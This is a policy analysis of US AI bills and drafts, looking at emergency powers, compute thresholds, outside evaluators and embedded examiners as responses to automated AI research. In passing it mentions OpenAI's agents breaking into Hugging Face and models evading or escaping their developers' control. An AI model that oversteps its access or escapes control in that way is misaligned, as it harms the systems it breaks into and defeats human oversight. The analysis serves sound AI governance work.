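The emergency powers would take effect about three months before agents could finish three-month projects, and the other measures would take effect 15 months after agents could do so. Even if the president signed the bill today, the other measures would start in June 2028, about five months too late. Hashim and colleagues call this 18-month wait the draft's biggest problem. In the feedback model, the wait alone is longer than the time from full automation to a tenfold pace.

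Some of the wait has a purpose, because evaluators need training and officials need time to write standards. But some duties need less preparation than others. California's duties for developers began three months after its law was signed. Companies already collect data on how they use AI in research, so SAFE could require them to report it within weeks and leave the full testing system until later.

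The July version of FRONTIER has a shorter schedule, but parts of it look unrealistic. It gives the Commerce Department 180 days to write rules on safety frameworks and on licensing the outside verifiers, and it requires notice and comment. That procedure's waiting periods alone can take 186 days, and agencies have usually missed deadlines like this one.

FRONTIER itself lists what a safety framework must contain, and it requires large developers to publish one within a year even if the department is late. But assessments of the largest developers can't begin until the licensing rules exist, because only licensed verifiers can carry them out.

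### Emergency powers that miss a speed-up

An emergency order is the fastest response in any of these bills. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, FRONTIER would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development or deployment of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Department order companies to act, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026)).

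These powers depend on a model being dangerous, and a faster pace of research might not count as a danger. FRONTIER defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without real human oversight, or a model evading control. If a company reported that its models did most of its research and that the pace of progress had doubled, officials would still have to show that a particular model posed one of these dangers.

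SAFE's emergency power has a similar limit. Jacobs describes it as authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The part of SAFE that directly addresses the pace of research, the power to limit growth, probably falls under the 18-month wait.

Congress could close this gap by letting officials order a short pause when a company crosses a threshold for research automation, such as the doubling in Anthropic's policy. This trigger would cause more false alarms than one based on imminent harm, so the order should expire quickly unless officials find further evidence.

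Whether a developer must report an incident also depends on how the rule defines one. SB 53 counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, a condition that the July text of FRONTIER doesn't include. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so SB 53 would have required a report only on other grounds. FRONTIER would have required one if the break-in counted as loss of control.

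Anthropic's draft bill has the most demanding test. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026, and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises it. The danger must be foreseeable and imminent, meet the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department must then persuade a federal court, and no other agency may suspend a model.

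Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the court would not defer to the department or to outside evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model could harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim credits Anthropic with better security provisions than FRONTIER's and with addressing the risks of automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the wording that overrides state laws, and suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other complaints.

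### Is training computation still a useful trigger?

Training computation is easy to check, but it does not measure ability that models gain in other ways. FRONTIER partly accounts for this by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, but it does not count the computation a model uses after deployment.

More efficient training is a bigger problem. If the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about 10^25 in two years, far below the threshold. Yet the July text lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it. They must review it at least every two years, and any increase takes effect no sooner than 180 days after they publish the final rule.

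Raising the threshold protects small developers once ordinary models start to pass it. But a small, efficient model can be dangerous and still fall below a fixed threshold, and an official who can only raise it can't correct that.

The EU's rule is more flexible. The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold by delegated act, and Parliament and the Council normally have three months to object, which either can extend by three more. The Commission can also designate an individual model as risky based on other criteria, such as its abilities or number of users, and a panel of scientists can alert it to such models. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will. This is a working conditional rule with a short detection lag, but it triggers duties such as risk assessment and reporting and does not limit the pace of research.

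The Carnegie Endowment (2025) makes the more basic objection that single models are the wrong target. Powerful AI systems combine several models with other software and hardware, so each model could look harmless in a test while the whole system is dangerous. One answer is to regulate companies instead. FRONTIER's strictest duties apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. But a company must also have trained a model above the computation threshold, so these duties still depend partly on single models. A spending test would also miss a small company that found a much cheaper way to build such a system.

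For a rule on automated research, a share of research spending or computing power would be more relevant than the size of any one training run.

### Who checks the measurements?

Several proposals rely on outside evaluators to check developers' data, so the evaluators' incentives matter. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but certify their own competence, and the developer could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, quoted by Hashim, expects evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding audits at the lowest price.

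FRONTIER's licences are a partial remedy. The department would have to revoke a licence if a verifier lost its independence from the industry, if its methods became obsolete, or if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe and it had not flagged the problem. This gives verifiers a reason to be careful, but revocation comes after the mistake. Under SAFE, the government would do the testing itself, so there would be no competition for customers.

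Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that no private market for such checks exists yet, and recommends that the government do the work first and hand it over gradually. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) likewise suggests that, with only about five frontier companies, government assessment could be faster and more independent.

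The same critique identifies a loophole in one developer's blueprint for federal rules, which requires the testing centre to evaluate models before release. The centre cannot block a model, and the developer may release it if the tests run past a deadline. If the centre were understaffed, models would therefore be released by default before testing was finished. Kornbluh puts the centre's budget at about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion the FDA spends on drug oversight.

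MONITOR reverses the default by keeping a model off the market until officials approve it. Developers would then want the testing centre to have enough staff, much as waste companies wanted the EPA to finish its standards. However, MONITOR requires approval only for release, so a developer could still use an unapproved model internally to build the next one. SAFE's tests would also cover internal deployment.

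### False alarms and political abuse

Officials who can stop a model within days can also harm a company without good reason. They could misread a test, or a president could punish a disfavoured company and spare its rivals. MONITOR creates more opportunities for such abuse than an emergency power, because officials can hold up any release by failing to approve it.

Anthropic's draft requires a court to agree before officials can block anything. Hashim attributes this to the company's conflict with the executive branch and quotes Mowshowitz's view that Anthropic fears enforcement against itself more than weak enforcement against everyone. The worry is reasonable, but if every order must wait for a full court case, it could come too late to address an imminent danger.

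A compromise would let officials act first and require a judge to review the order soon afterwards. For example, the order could lapse after two weeks unless a court extended it. Officials could then respond to an emergency without waiting for a trial, and a false alarm would delay a company by two weeks. Published thresholds would add some protection, because a judge could check whether officials had applied the same test to other companies.

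### Repeal and foreign developers

Congress could weaken any of these laws, as it weakened its automatic spending cuts. Even without a repeal, it could give the testing centre too little money to run the tests. Funding the centre through fees on developers would make this harder. Kornbluh points to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which has its own source of funding.

State laws also provide some backup. SAFE's sponsors describe it as a minimum that states may exceed, so state rules could remain if Congress weakened the federal ones. Anthropic's draft would override state laws on frontier AI and give the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or models. Strengthening the rules would then take another act of Congress, which is the slowest route.

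Foreign developers are harder to regulate. FRONTIER covers any company that makes a frontier model available in American commerce, wherever the company is based. But it can't control a model that a foreign company trains and uses in its own country, and an intelligence explosion would probably start with a company's internal use of its models.

Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones. Chinese developers train models on the outputs of American models and could steal American methods, so an American slowdown would leave them less to copy. This is plausible for developers who rely heavily on copying, but they could still make progress of their own, and they might build a growing lead if the slowdown lasted for years. A short pause would carry much less of this risk than a permanent limit. Lifland and colleagues recommend moving to an international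 agreement as early as possible, although preparing to verify one would take years.

### Supervision without a trigger

Several proposals would place examiners inside companies permanently, so that nobody has to decide when supervision should begin. Kelly's framework would give federal examiners full access to models and facilities during development. It cites bank examiners, nuclear inspectors and the Pentagon staff who work inside weapons factories. SAFE would also put government evaluators inside companies. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, calls independent monitors one of the most promising suggestions. An expert report for Governor Newsom recommends that state-licensed auditors oversee the largest developers continuously, and that the state have the power to shut down a dangerous model.

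Permanent examiners could shorten the detection lag more than any reporting rule. They could notice changes that a trigger would miss because its drafters did not anticipate them. For example, they could notice that researchers had stopped reviewing AI-written code, or that a company had moved most of its computing power to automated research. Examiners would also make it harder for a company to hide or redefine a measurement.

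Supervisors still have to act on what they find. The Federal Reserve's own review of Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, found that Fed examiners had identified serious weaknesses but had not forced the bank to fix them quickly enough. Examiners who spend years inside a company may also come to share its outlook. Rotating them between companies would reduce this problem, though each new team would need time to learn how its company works. AI companies can also hire away good examiners.

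Supervision could also begin before most of the powers in the bills take effect. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. These auditors would be in place before Congress could pass any of the bills, but companies would choose them and decide how much access to give them.

An emergency power would make such supervision much more useful. If examiners noticed within two weeks that a company's pace had doubled after full automation, and officials took another month to issue an order, the order would take effect about six months before the pace reached tenfold in the feedback model. This would require examiners to be in place already and the law to accept a sharp acceleration as grounds for an order.
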